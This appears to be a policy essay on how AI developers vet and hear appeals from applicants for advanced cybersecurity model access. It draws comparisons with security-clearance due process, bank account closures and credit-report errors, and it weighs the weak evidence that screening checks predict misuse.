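Either side can appeal to DOHA's Appeal Board, whose *DOHA Appeal Board Decisions* cover contractors for the Defense Department and more than 30 other departments and agencies. The board looks for errors in the judge's decision and accepts no new evidence, so an applicant who pays off a debt after the hearing can't submit the receipt on appeal. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00403* (2026), the applicant had no lawyer, and the board ruled on April 15, 2026, more than 11 months after the statement of reasons. An applicant who receives a final denial generally has to wait a year from the first unfavorable decision before reapplying.

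DOHA is part of the Defense Department, so its judges are less independent than federal court judges, but they are independent of the officials who proposed the refusal, and they publish their reasoning. An AI company could copy both features without involving a court.

### Why government employees have weaker appeals

Civilian employees and service members also get a statement of reasons, but the DOHA judge who hears their appeal under the office's *Personal Appearance Program* only recommends a result. The appeals board of the person's military service or department then decides. The U.S. Army's *Personnel Security Appeals Board (PSAB)* has three members and gives people 30 days to submit a written appeal if they don't want to appear before a judge. It also decides the cases of Army contractors who need access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra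 restrictions.

Critics have long objected to these boards. According to ClearanceJobs, the boards ruled behind closed doors, gave no explanation and could substitute their own judgment for the judge's.

The Pentagon has recently tried to improve this route. ClearanceJobs' *DoD makes significant changes to security clearance due process procedures* (2025) explains that until December 2024, employees and service members could respond only in writing before DCSA decided. They met a judge only if they appealed. The Pentagon then introduced hearings before the decision, but DCSA both proposed the refusals and ran the hearings. A Pentagon legal opinion ended that program in June 2026 because of concerns about independence, and DCSA must now send all such cases to DOHA, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon legal opinion ends DCSA security clearance hearing program* (2026).

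### What a court will review

Someone who loses a clearance appeal can rarely get a court to reconsider the decision. The main reason is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval submarine facility after the Navy refused him a clearance, partly because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The Supreme Court held that the board could not examine whether the refusal was right. The Court said that predicting whether someone will compromise secrets is the executive branch's job, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. The board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed proper procedure.

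*Egan* concerned a claim under a federal employment statute, so it did not decide whether courts could hear constitutional claims. In *Lee v. Garland*, an FBI employee who had lost his clearance and his job alleged violations of the First and Fifth Amendments. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that courts could not hear such constitutional claims, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains.

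In April 2026, another appeals court ruled against a former Homeland Security employee on his claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination. The Seventh Circuit took a softer view of *Egan*, holding that it does not remove a court's power to hear such a case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). But *Egan* does require the court to defer to the executive branch, so he still lost. HRD's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* describes the practical effect as the same as under the stricter view.

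### Revocations aimed at critics

The *Egan* rule assumes that officials are making a judgment about security. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has revoked the clearances of many political opponents, and courts have had to decide whether the rule still applies to those revocations.

Mark Zaid is a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers and others in disputes with the government. In March 2025, a presidential memorandum withdrew security clearances from him and 14 other people. He sued, and in December a federal judge, Amir Ali, blocked the government from applying the memorandum to him (Associated Press, 2025).

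According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali reasoned that Zaid was challenging the revocation of his clearance without any individual process, rather than asking the court to judge whether he was a security risk. Ali found that the revocation was probably retaliation for Zaid's choice of clients, which would violate the First Amendment. He also found that it probably violated due process, because it damaged Zaid's reputation and kept him from his chosen work without giving him a chance to respond. The order still allows an agency to revoke the clearance for independent reasons through its normal procedures.

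The government restored Zaid's access in January 2026 and appealed. It argued that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). In a brief supporting Zaid, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) replied that nothing in the Constitution's text rules out court review, and that the president's power over clearances cannot be unlimited because Congress has passed laws on them. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July.

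The same appeals court is also considering executive orders that revoked the clearances of four law firms and imposed other penalties on them. Lower courts struck down all four. At the May 14 argument, Neomi Rao, one of the three judges, questioned whether precedent allows the court to resolve the dispute over clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. Her doubt is reasonable, since *Lee v. Garland* is that court's own precedent. If the judges accept Ali's distinction, people could challenge a revocation that skipped the normal process, but the distinction would help someone who received a hearing before a biased official much less.

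Revocations without a hearing have continued. On August 7, 2026, a Pentagon spokesman announced on social media that Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, had lost his clearance for disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Kendall, who denies this, had publicly questioned how quickly the government had modified a jet donated by Qatar. According to his lawyer, Zaid, he received no statement of reasons, and the Pentagon didn't tell him which information it meant. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that Kendall plans to sue with others who lost their clearances. The Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) adds that 37 other current and former officials lost theirs in August 2025.

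These cases show that written procedures give limited protection when the people in charge can skip them. They are also relevant to Anthropic's Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in every review. An applicant can't normally bring a constitutional claim against a private company. If officials caused the refusal, the applicant might have a claim against the government, but would first have to find out that officials were responsible. *Egan* may not protect officials in such a case, since an ordinary user of a commercial model receives no classified information. But the government would probably argue that *Egan*'s reasoning applies to any national security judgment.

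### Why banks can't give honest reasons

A US bank must keep its suspicious activity reports secret from the customer, and an employee who deliberately reveals one faces up to five years in prison. In Britain, the similar offense of tipping off carries up to two years. The secrecy is meant to keep a suspect from moving the money or destroying records while the authorities investigate.

American law lets a bank discuss the transactions behind a report, as long as it doesn't reveal that the report exists. In theory, the bank could tell a customer that it is closing the account because of unexplained cash deposits, but many customers would then guess that the bank had reported them.

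A bank can also reveal that it has reported a customer by staying silent. Suppose it closes 1,000 accounts and has reported 100 of the customers. If it explains its decision to the other 900, the 100 who hear nothing can work out that they were reported. The safest policy for the bank is to tell all 1,000 only that it made a business decision, which denies 900 of them an explanation that no secrecy law forbids.

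Banks' reporting rules don't cover an AI developer's decisions about model access, so the developer can give reasons to most refused applicants and withhold them from a few, unless a court order or an agreement with the government forbids disclosing them.

### Rights when a bank closes an account

Britain has recently strengthened customers' rights, partly because of a dispute between the politician Nigel Farage and the private bank Coutts. Coutts closed his accounts in 2023, and he obtained the bank's internal file on him by using his right to see his personal data. The file discussed his political views at length. A law firm hired by the bank's owner found that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, but that Coutts had also considered his views. He would probably not have learned that his views had played a part from the bank's explanation.

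British payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account opened since April 28, 2026. They must also explain the decision specifically enough for the customer to understand it, and tell the customer how to complain. A provider can act faster and give no explanation in some cases of suspected serious crime, or where an explanation would be illegal. A customer unhappy with the provider's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers and can make decisions that bind the provider. These rules cover closures, so they don't help someone who never got an account.

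EU law covers refusals, but only for basic consumer accounts. A bank must decide within ten business days of receiving a complete application and give its reasons in writing if it refuses. It usually has to give two months' notice and reasons before closing such an account. It can withhold the reasons if disclosing them would harm national security or undermine the rules against money laundering.

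The United States has no comparable general right. In August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, an order against refusing customers for their political or religious views or their lawful business. It directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticizing banks and to look for banks that had refused people because of their views or business. It also directed the Small Business Administration to have its lenders find and reinstate customers they had wrongly turned away. The order may prevent some refusals, but it doesn't entitle a customer to an explanation or an appeal, and it does little for someone whose bank confused them with another person.

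### A false match at a car dealership

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ordered his TransUnion credit report, and the report carried an alert that he might be on the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. The dealer refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, although it could have compared dates of birth too.

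When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy without the alert, then mentioned the alert in a separate letter. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who received similar letters over about seven months. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not seek damages in federal court over the alerts. The Court accepted that TransUnion had harmed 1,853 of them by sending reports on them to businesses during the period. The alerts on the other 6,332 people, or 77%, had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the Court compared this to leaving a defamatory letter in a drawer.

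An AI developer that screens names can make the same mistake. Comparing dates of birth would help, but a reviewer should also ask the applicant about a possible match before refusing. The applicant could often settle the question with a passport. An applicant who isn't asked might reapply several times and match the same stranger each time.

Ramirez could sue because US law regulates companies that sell reports on consumers. If a bank refuses an account because of such a report, the bank must name the company that supplied the report. The customer can then get the report and dispute errors, which the company must usually investigate within 30 days. A developer that buys reports on individual applicants may have similar duties, depending on what the reports contain and how it uses them. An applicant has far fewer legal rights if the developer made the match itself.

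### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic emails applicants its decision or a request for more information. If it turns them down, they can apply again after seven days. It recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has better evidence. It also suggests checking that the application came from the right account and used the right type of verification, so some refusals may result from administrative mistakes.

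Anthropic doesn't promise to tell unsuccessful applicants why it refused them, and its instructions for them include no way to appeal. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It doesn't promise to let the user explain the activity first.

OpenAI lets an applicant try identity verification again if the system offers another attempt. Its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, and its troubleshooting page describes no other appeal. When users lose access because their account security or plan no longer qualifies, OpenAI tells them which requirement they fail, but correcting the problem doesn't automatically restore access. Users affected by OpenAI's verification fault also have to reapply, even though they didn't cause it.

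OpenAI invites approved users to contact support if a safeguard blocks a clearly defensive request. Oddly, applicants cannot question the refusal of their whole application, even though it can affect months of work.

Someone who has since earned a certificate may need only to reapply, and the seven-day wait is far shorter than the year that a contractor's employee usually faces. But reapplying doesn't help someone whose evidence was already good and whose reviewer misread it, because they don't know what to change and the next reviewer may repeat the mistake.

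### EU rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make some of these decisions, for example if they are necessary for a contract, but it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The article protects individuals, so a testing firm can't use it to challenge being refused. It could help an independent researcher in Lisbon who is refused Anthropic's Defense tier or OpenAI's Blue. She would have to show that no human meaningfully took part in the decision, and neither company publishes enough about its process to tell whether one did. She would also have to show that the refusal affected her significantly, which would be easier if she made her living from bug bounties than if security were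 her hobby.

Having an employee approve each result might not be enough to take a developer outside the EU rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a failed check by an identity verification company if the developer always follows the result.

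In 2025 the court also ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person subject to such a decision can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court weighs that objection against the person's right to an explanation. These rulings support a right to an explanation where Article 22 applies, but they don't establish that Article 22 covers decisions about model access. Even if it doesn't, the researcher can ask for a copy of her personal data, as Farage did in Britain, though the developer may be able to withhold some of it.

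### Whether reasons help attackers

Developers have a fair argument for not explaining their refusals. If a company tells an attacker that it refused him because his payment card matched one from a banned account, he will use another card next time. A detailed explanation could also reveal another customer's complaint or a tip from the police, and writing it takes reviewers' time.

The argument for withholding reasons is much weaker when the reason for refusal is ordinary. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it wants from a small testing firm. Telling Ridgeway, the invented firm from earlier sections, that its second tester's certificate has expired gives an attacker almost nothing that isn't on the help page. The same is true of pointing out a broken link or a company name that doesn't match the register.

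Withholding reasons also gives limited protection against attackers, because they can learn from repeated refusals. Suppose an attacker suspects that one of eight details in his application caused the refusal. If he can reapply every seven days, he can change one detail at a time and find it within about two months. With eight false identities, he could test all eight details at once. The extra identities cost money and may leave traces that the developer can connect, so giving reasons would still save him some effort. But an honest firm won't run such tests, and may give up if it isn't told why it was refused.

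A developer could therefore decide how much of a reason to disclose based on what it would reveal. It should tell applicants about any published requirement they failed to meet. If it has negative information about them, such as a conviction or a link to a sanctioned owner, it should tell them enough to correct a mistake, without naming a confidential source. It should withhold the technical signals it uses to detect fraud, but a second reviewer should check those signals.

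Some applicants would then get only a vague answer and might guess that they had triggered a fraud check. Banks avoid this problem by giving no explanation to anyone. It matters less for a developer because a refused attacker has no money with the developer to move before the police arrive. If the developer is helping with a police investigation, it can delay the explanation.

### A workable appeal for each tier

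Defensive access needs an appeal that is quick and takes little staff time, because it has the most applicants and the least dangerous permissions. The refusal should state one or more standard reasons, such as "we could not confirm your identity" or "your description does not show regular security work". The applicant could reply with a short statement and new documents, without waiting seven days. Someone who didn't handle the first application would decide within five business days and could grant access directly. If 300 people a month appealed and each case took 20 minutes, appeals would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

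For offensive access, such as Anthropic's Red Team tier or OpenAI's Red, the developer should send a statement of reasons that lists each concern and the evidence for it. Suppose a reviewer rejects Ridgeway because its holding company appears to have a sanctioned shareholder. Ridgeway would get ten business days to reply and could ask for a video call. It might show that the shareholder only has the same name as the sanctioned person, or that he sold his shares last year. Unlike DOHA's Appeal Board, the reviewer should accept new evidence, since the aim is to decide whether Ridgeway should have access now.

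The appeal should go to somebody outside the sales department and the team that made the original decision. Several developers could pay for a shared outside panel, much as financial firms pay for Britain's financial ombudsman. The panel would decide within two weeks, and its decision should normally bind the developer. If the panel could only make recommendations, the developer could ignore them, as the military appeals boards could ignore a judge's recommendation. A senior executive could still block access in an emergency, but should have to give the panel written reasons.

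When withdrawing access, the developer has to act before asking questions. If an account seems to be attacking a hospital, the developer should suspend it immediately. It should then tell the firm within two business days which activity caused the suspension, unless that would interfere with a police investigation. A testing firm in the middle of a contract can't wait months, so the developer should aim to decide the appeal within a week and, where possible, suspend only the user involved. If the developer caused the problem, as OpenAI did with its verification fault, it should review the affected users first, without making them start again.

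When the government objects to an applicant for Specialized Access, the developer should tell the applicant so, if the law allows it. A reviewer who is cleared to see government secrets, and who works for neither the developer nor the agency that objected, should then read the whole file. The applicant would get a summary as specific as secrecy permits and could answer it in writing. The reviewer would look for mistaken identity, outdated facts and reasons unrelated to security, such as the applicant's politics, and would aim to finish within 30 days.

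This reviewer could correct a developer's mistake but might not be able to overrule the government. If it can't, the developer could still offer Red Team Access with extra conditions, unless the government's objection also covers that tier. The developer should publish each year how many applicants it refused because of a government objection and how often the reviewer disagreed. Those figures would not help the individual applicant, but Congress and the press could use them to check whether officials were using security reviews for purposes other than security.

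## How well the checks predict misuse

Most of the criteria discussed so far assume that people with a particular finding, such as debt, misuse their access more often than other people do. Testing that assumption means recording what a check found about a large group of people, then following them for years to see who misuses their access. An appeal can show that a debt belongs to somebody else, or that an applicant only shares a name with a sanctioned person, but it can't show whether debt is linked to misuse.

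### What the clearance factors rest on

The consulting firm EASI Consult looked for such tests when it reviewed the research behind the adjudicative guidelines for the Director of National Intelligence. It wrote four papers, each on a group of guidelines. EASI Consult (2009) deals with allegiance, foreign ties and outside activities, and EASI Consult (2010) with finances. The paper on finances sorts the evidence into three levels:

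- **Level 1** compares the facts that an investigation collects with real security violations. An example is whether caught spies had more debts than their colleagues.
- **Level 2** uses similar misconduct at work in place of security violations. An example is whether corrupt police officers had more debts than honest ones.
- **Level 3** also replaces the facts with the personality traits or circumstances thought to lie behind them. An example is whether people with poor self-control steal more at work.

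Each step down the list adds an assumption. Anyone who uses Level 3 evidence to refuse a person with debts must assume that the debts came from poor self-control and that stealing office equipment resembles selling secrets.

EASI Consult found very little Level 1 evidence. For allegiance and foreign ties, it found no study of how well the issues in a person's file predict later violations. For finances, it found three studies of spies, but none showed how accurate predictions from a person's financial history would be. For decades, therefore, decisions about people's careers under the guidelines had rested on policy, experience and plausible argument.

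No published study appears to have tested since then whether the issues found in clearance investigations predict later incidents. PERSEREC's 2024 analysis drew on some of the necessary data, but it compared outcomes by race, ethnicity and gender. A validation study would take the issues that investigators found in people's backgrounds in, say, 2015 and check which of those people had caused an incident by 2025. The government is well placed to do this because it approves nearly everyone it investigates, including many people with such issues, and can observe their later conduct.

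### Money troubles

EASI Consult considers a 2003 dissertation by Thompson the best of the Level 1 studies. It compares 40 caught spies with 40 members of the intelligence community who were presumably not spies and were similar to them in gender, age, education, and military and marital status. Nineteen of the spies and four of the others had a history of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, foreclosure or a payment more than 90 days late.

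That is a large difference, but Thompson started with known spies and looked back for money troubles. The result therefore doesn't show how likely someone with money troubles is to spy, which is what an adjudicator needs to know. The comparison group may also have had fewer money troubles than most people, since people who work in intelligence have normally passed a financial check already. Some of the spies' problems may have begun after they got their clearances, too late for an initial check to find them.

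Much of the other research on American spies comes from PERSEREC, where Herbig compiled nearly every known case from 1947 to 2007. Debt was a motive for 30% to 40% of the spies, depending on the period, but only 3% to 5% had declared bankruptcy, so a rule against bankrupts would have missed almost all of them. Herbig's work describes spies very well, but it has no comparison group, and many of the spies never held a clearance. Stone's study of 100 spies also lacks a comparison group, and nobody else checked how Stone coded their characteristics.

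In the only sizable Level 2 study, Oppler and colleagues compared employees' histories with their later conduct. The study covered 2,519 employees of a federal agency who had filled in a government vetting questionnaire. The researchers classed employees as having a troubled history if the employees reported a bankruptcy, tax lien or court judgment for debt in the past seven years, or a debt more than 180 days overdue. They then checked which employees had committed financial misconduct at work, which included theft, misuse of official credit cards and failure to pay debts.

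| | Later financial misconduct | No recorded misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled history | 147 (31.3%) | 322 | 469 |
| No troubled history | 371 (18.1%) | 1,679 | 2,050 |

The correlation is 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. EASI Consult classes correlations from 0.10 to 0.23 as weak. More than two-thirds of the employees with a troubled history had no recorded misconduct, and most of the misconduct came from employees without one. The study used money problems at home to predict money problems at work. An unpaid credit card has less in common with writing an exploit for a criminal, so the correlation probably overstates how well debt would predict misuse of a model.

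The mitigating conditions are no better tested. EASI Consult found some research on whether people repeat their financial mistakes, including evidence that counseling after a bankruptcy helps. It found nothing on whether someone who has repaid a debt is then less likely to commit a security violation.

### Foreign ties

Herbig found that 51% of 37 spies caught between 1990 and 2007 had foreign business or professional connections, and 49% had foreign cultural ties. Herbig's report gives two different figures, 58% and 41%, for the share of the same group with foreign relatives or close friends. By comparison, in a sample of people under investigation for top-level access, investigators found any issue under the foreign influence guideline for 16.9% and important issues for 7.6%.

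EASI Consult concludes from this that foreign relationships are much more common among spies. They probably are, but the figures don't measure the same thing. Herbig counted ties, while the investigators counted only ties they considered a possible problem, so an aunt in Canada who raised no concern might appear only in Herbig's count. Some of the spies may also have made their foreign contacts after they got access, or through the spying.

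Divided loyalties were a motive for 29 of the 37 spies and the only motive for eight. But among the spies who were recruited by someone, foreign intelligence services recruited eight, acquaintances four, and a relative only one. This modestly supports asking who directs and pays an applicant, and not asking about the applicant's family.

The number of people with foreign ties who never spy matters more than any of this. Herbig estimated that fewer than 50 Americans were spying in any one year from 1950 to 2007. If 50 were spying, 29 of them had foreign relatives or friends, and 100,000 clearance holders had such ties, then only about one in 3,400 of those holders would have been a spy. The real proportion could be far lower, since EASI Consult could only guess that many thousands of holders had foreign ties.

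Research on dual citizens has found that, on average, they identify less strongly with the United States than naturalized citizens who gave up their old nationality. But it has also found that people can hold two national identities and move between them without feeling any conflict, although the guidelines tend to be written as if they can't.

### Crime, computer misuse and risk-taking

Past conduct is more likely to predict future conduct when the two are alike. Criminologists have tested this for ordinary crime, and the more useful finding for a developer is how quickly the link weakens over time. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) followed people whose first arrest was in New York State in 1980. Among those arrested at 18, the risk of another arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years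 for robbery and 3.8 years for burglary.

These studies didn't cover hackers, so the periods they found can't simply become a rule for cyber-capable models. They still support the clearance system's practice of discounting old offenses, and they make it hard to justify refusing Dana, the invented bug bounty hunter, over a break-in 15 years ago. A recent conviction for computer intrusion deserves weight mainly because the crime closely resembles the conduct a developer fears, but nobody has measured how often convicted intruders would misuse a model.

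The research on personality has larger samples, but the correlations it finds are mostly weak. Across 83 studies, conscientious employees misbehaved less at work, with a correlation of -0.23. Anxious, easily upset employees misbehaved slightly more (0.14 across 24 studies). Poor self-control correlated more strongly with gambling, dangerous driving and other risky behavior, at about 0.35.

The differences look bigger when researchers compare extreme groups. Collins and Schmidt tested imprisoned white-collar criminals and a roughly similar group of managers. The criminals scored 0.87 standard deviations lower on a responsibility scale, but the gap was only 0.57 in a second sample. On a socialization scale, the gap was about one standard deviation in both samples. The criminals took the test after their convictions, so their scores may reflect some effects of prison as well as the causes of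 crime.

None of this gives a developer a usable check. An applicant with something to hide can give conscientious answers on a personality test.

The strongest correlations in either paper are for intentions. In Beck and Ajzen's study of students, the intention to cheat, lie or shoplift correlated at 0.52 with doing so. Studies of speeding and academic cheating found that adding past behavior to intentions improved predictions only modestly. An honest answer about intentions would therefore be more useful than a long record of past behavior, but applicants who intend to misuse a model won't answer honestly.

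### When misusers are rare

How far a flag should count against an applicant depends on the share of flagged applicants who would really misuse access:

share = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate of misusers, d is the check's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate.

In a hypothetical program with 20,000 applicants, 20 (0.1%) would misuse access. The program's check detects 60% of misusers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so it flags 12 of the 20 misusers and 1,998 of the 19,980 harmless applicants. Only 12 of the 2,010 flagged people, or 0.6%, are misusers. If the developer refuses everyone flagged, it turns away about 167 harmless applicants for each misuser it stops.

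The check still cuts the share of misusers by more than half, from 0.1% of applicants to about 0.044% of those the developer admits (eight of 17,990 people). It also turns away a tenth of the honest applicants.

The next table replaces the imaginary check's assumed accuracy with the rates from two studies of money troubles, applied to the same 20,000 applicants. In Thompson's comparison, a check for financial trouble would have flagged 47.5% of the spies and 10% of the others. In the study of federal employees, the figures were 28.4% of those who later misbehaved and 16.1% of those who didn't.

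| Check | Misusers flagged | Harmless applicants flagged | Harmless per misuser | Misuser rate among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented check | 12 | 1,998 | 167 | 0.044% |
| Money troubles, as accurate as in Thompson's comparison | 9.5 | 1,998 | 210 | 0.058% |
| Money troubles, as accurate as in the study of federal employees | 5.7 | 3,215 | 566 | 0.085% |

In the last row, the developer refuses 16% of its applicants, but the rate among those it admits barely changes. This is the main reason to leave ordinary debt out of the criteria, and it would apply even if privacy were not a concern.

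The share of flagged applicants who are misusers depends as much on the base rate as on the check's accuracy. If 200 of the 20,000 applicants were misusers, the invented check would flag 120 of them along with 1,980 harmless people, so about one flagged applicant in 18 would be a misuser. If only two were misusers, it would be about one in 1,670. The same check could therefore make sense for an open application form that attracts criminals and be close to useless for a list of invited companies.

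With 167 false refusals for each misuser caught, refusing everyone the check flags is worthwhile only if the average misuser would do more than 167 times as much damage as the average false refusal. That is quite possible for exploit development, because one successful attack on a hospital can cost many millions of dollars. It is much less likely for malware analysis, because the permissions help an attacker less and the refused applicants include people who defend hospitals.

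A developer can improve these numbers by reviewing flagged applicants instead of automatically refusing them. Suppose a reviewer examines all 2,010, correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones and mistakenly clears a quarter of the misusers. The developer would then refuse nine misusers and about 200 harmless people, or about 22 harmless people for each misuser. Compared with refusing everyone flagged, this admits three more misusers and about 1,800 more harmless applicants. At an hour per case, the reviews would take one person about a year.

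Adding checks is less helpful if any one of them can lead to refusal, because more harmless applicants get flagged. Five unrelated checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless applicants would together flag about 23% of them. Clearance files suggest that different checks do flag different people. In one sample that EASI Consult describes, 113 people had important financial issues, and no more than 12 of them also had an important issue under any other guideline.

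### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a highly accurate lie detector. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure.

| | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
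|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners set the test to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Examiners set it to spare innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The first setting fails about 200 innocent employees for each spy it catches. The second fails about 20, but eight of the ten spies keep their access and can cite the test they passed. The council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees, although it might deter some people or prompt them to confess.

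The invented applicants for model access have the same base rate of one in 1,000, and the results are similar. Unlike the polygraph examiners, a developer can admit a doubtful applicant to a lower tier and watch what they do. But it could also repeat the examiners' second mistake by treating approved users as proven safe and relaxing its monitoring, which would make the misusers who got through harder to catch.

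### What banks' reports can show

Banks produce far more data on suspicious behavior than clearance offices do. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Europol found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities in the European Union investigated about 10% of such reports further, a share unchanged since 2006.

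Banks cite these figures as evidence that most of the work is wasted, though they have an interest in saying so because they pay for it. American officials reply that follow-up inquiries are the wrong measure, because agents can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, put the number of searches at about 30,000 a day. From a 2020 survey, GAO estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

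The 4% is probably too low as a measure of usefulness, because a report that nobody follows up today may connect two suspects five years from now. Neither of the officials' figures is a better measure. An agent may search a name and find nothing, so 30,000 searches a day don't show how many reports were useful, and the GAO figure is a count of investigators, not reports.

Estimates of how much criminal money the authorities intercept look worse. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime calculated in 2011 that they seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and most likely about 0.2%. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole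 affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances.

These estimates divide the amount seized, which is fairly well known, by total criminal income, which is a guess because criminals don't report it. Seizures also depend on police and courts as much as on banks. And the estimates can't include criminals who expected a bank to ask questions and so stayed out of the banking system or paid someone a large fee to get their money into it. The estimates are therefore decent evidence that most criminal money gets through, but poor evidence of what would happen without the checks.

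A more basic problem for an AI developer is that all of these figures describe what banks notice after a customer starts using an account. A developer deciding whom to give access needs to know whether the facts available on the first day predict which customers will later launder money. To find out, a bank would have to compare how often customers it had rated low, medium and high risk later turned out to be launderers. It would also have to adjust for watching the high-risk customers more closely, since closer monitoring finds more wrongdoing. The field experiments on banks don't answer the question either, because they tested whether banks ask for documents, not whether the documents identify criminals.

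An AI company's closest equivalent to a suspicious activity report is an alert from its monitoring. A company that publishes only the number of accounts it has banned would have the same problem as the banks, since that number could rise because misuse increased, detection improved, or reviewers became quicker to ban people.

### Respectable professionals

Developers give more weight to professional standing than security clearance reviews or bank customer checks do. Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin both had strong professional standing. Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, a company that helps victims of cyberattacks. Martin worked for DigitalMint, where he negotiated with ransomware gangs for their victims.

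In 2023 the two men and a third, also a negotiator at DigitalMint, carried out ransomware attacks of their own. They used BlackCat, a criminal service that supplied the malware in return for 20% of any ransom. Their targets included a medical device maker, a doctor's office and a drone manufacturer. One victim paid them about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. According to the Justice Department, Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to commit extortion. Prosecutors did not accuse the men's employers of taking part.

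If trusted access had existed in 2023, either man could have described his job truthfully and asked for help with malware analysis. His employer would have confirmed the job, as Peter Williams's employer would have confirmed his. An expected-activity profile wouldn't have helped much to detect misuse at first, because handling ransomware was part of the work. Having to prove the owner's permission would have been a bigger obstacle, at least for work inside a victim's network.

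The case also gives some support to checking applicants' finances, which the adapted criteria don't do. Goldberg told the FBI that he joined the scheme to get out of debt. People designing a vetting program just after his arrest would have been tempted to require credit reports.

But a single case shows only that a misuser can have debts and an excellent job, not how many harmless people have both too. Suppose 80% of harmless applicants have strong credentials. If only 40% of misusers do, strong credentials halve the risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%. If 80% of misusers do, credentials don't help predict misuse. The Goldberg and Martin cases are consistent with either possibility, and a hundred more cases wouldn't settle the question without a count of honest professionals.

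Court cases also overrepresent insiders like Goldberg, because investigators can find an American with a salary and a passport more easily than a hacker under a foreign government's protection. The number of insiders in these cases is therefore not good evidence that professionals are especially dangerous.

Even in the favorable version of that example, refusing everyone without strong credentials would turn away 3,996 harmless applicants while stopping 12 of the 20 misusers, or 333 for each misuser stopped. Requiring credentials for exploit development can still be sensible, because someone who can't do the work has little need for the permission. A developer should defend the requirement on the basis of need.

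### How good the evidence is

The ratings below cover only how well each check predicts what an applicant will do after admission. A check can also be useful for other reasons. For example, an identity check gives investigators someone to question.

| Check | Best available evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cases of stolen identities that passed; nothing on whether real identities predict good conduct | None |
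| Ownership and control | Experiments on whether companies and banks ask; nothing on whether the answers predict misuse | None |
| Recent crime in general | Large studies of repeat arrests, which also show that the risk fades | Moderate |
| Past computer misuse | Close resemblance to the feared conduct; no measured rate | Weak |
| Debt and bankruptcy | Backward-looking comparison of 80 people; a correlation of 0.13 among federal employees | Weak |
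| Foreign ties | Common among caught spies, but no proper comparison group | Weak |
| Personality and self-control | Many studies of misconduct at work, with mostly small correlations; easy to fake | Weak |
| Professional standing | Individual cases | None |
| Stated purpose | Known attackers have lied about it | None |
| Owner's permission for a test | Directly separates authorized from unauthorized work, but nobody has tested it as a check on applicants | None yet |
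| Monitoring after admission | Banks' reports help some investigations; the share of misuse that they catch is unknown | Weak, and it measures detection |

Developers could replace much of this table within a few years, because they see what approved users do with the model. They would have to publish, for each access tier:

- how many people and organizations applied, and how many the developer approved, refused or moved to a lower tier
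- the reasons for refusal, and how often an appeal or second reviewer reversed each one
- confirmed misuse among approved users, broken down by what each check had shown on the day of approval
- how often refused applicants later sent clearly malicious requests to the general model, compared with approved users before their approval
- the share of traffic that the developer monitored and could review afterward
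- the definition of misuse, which should separate a planned attack from a careless breach of the rules

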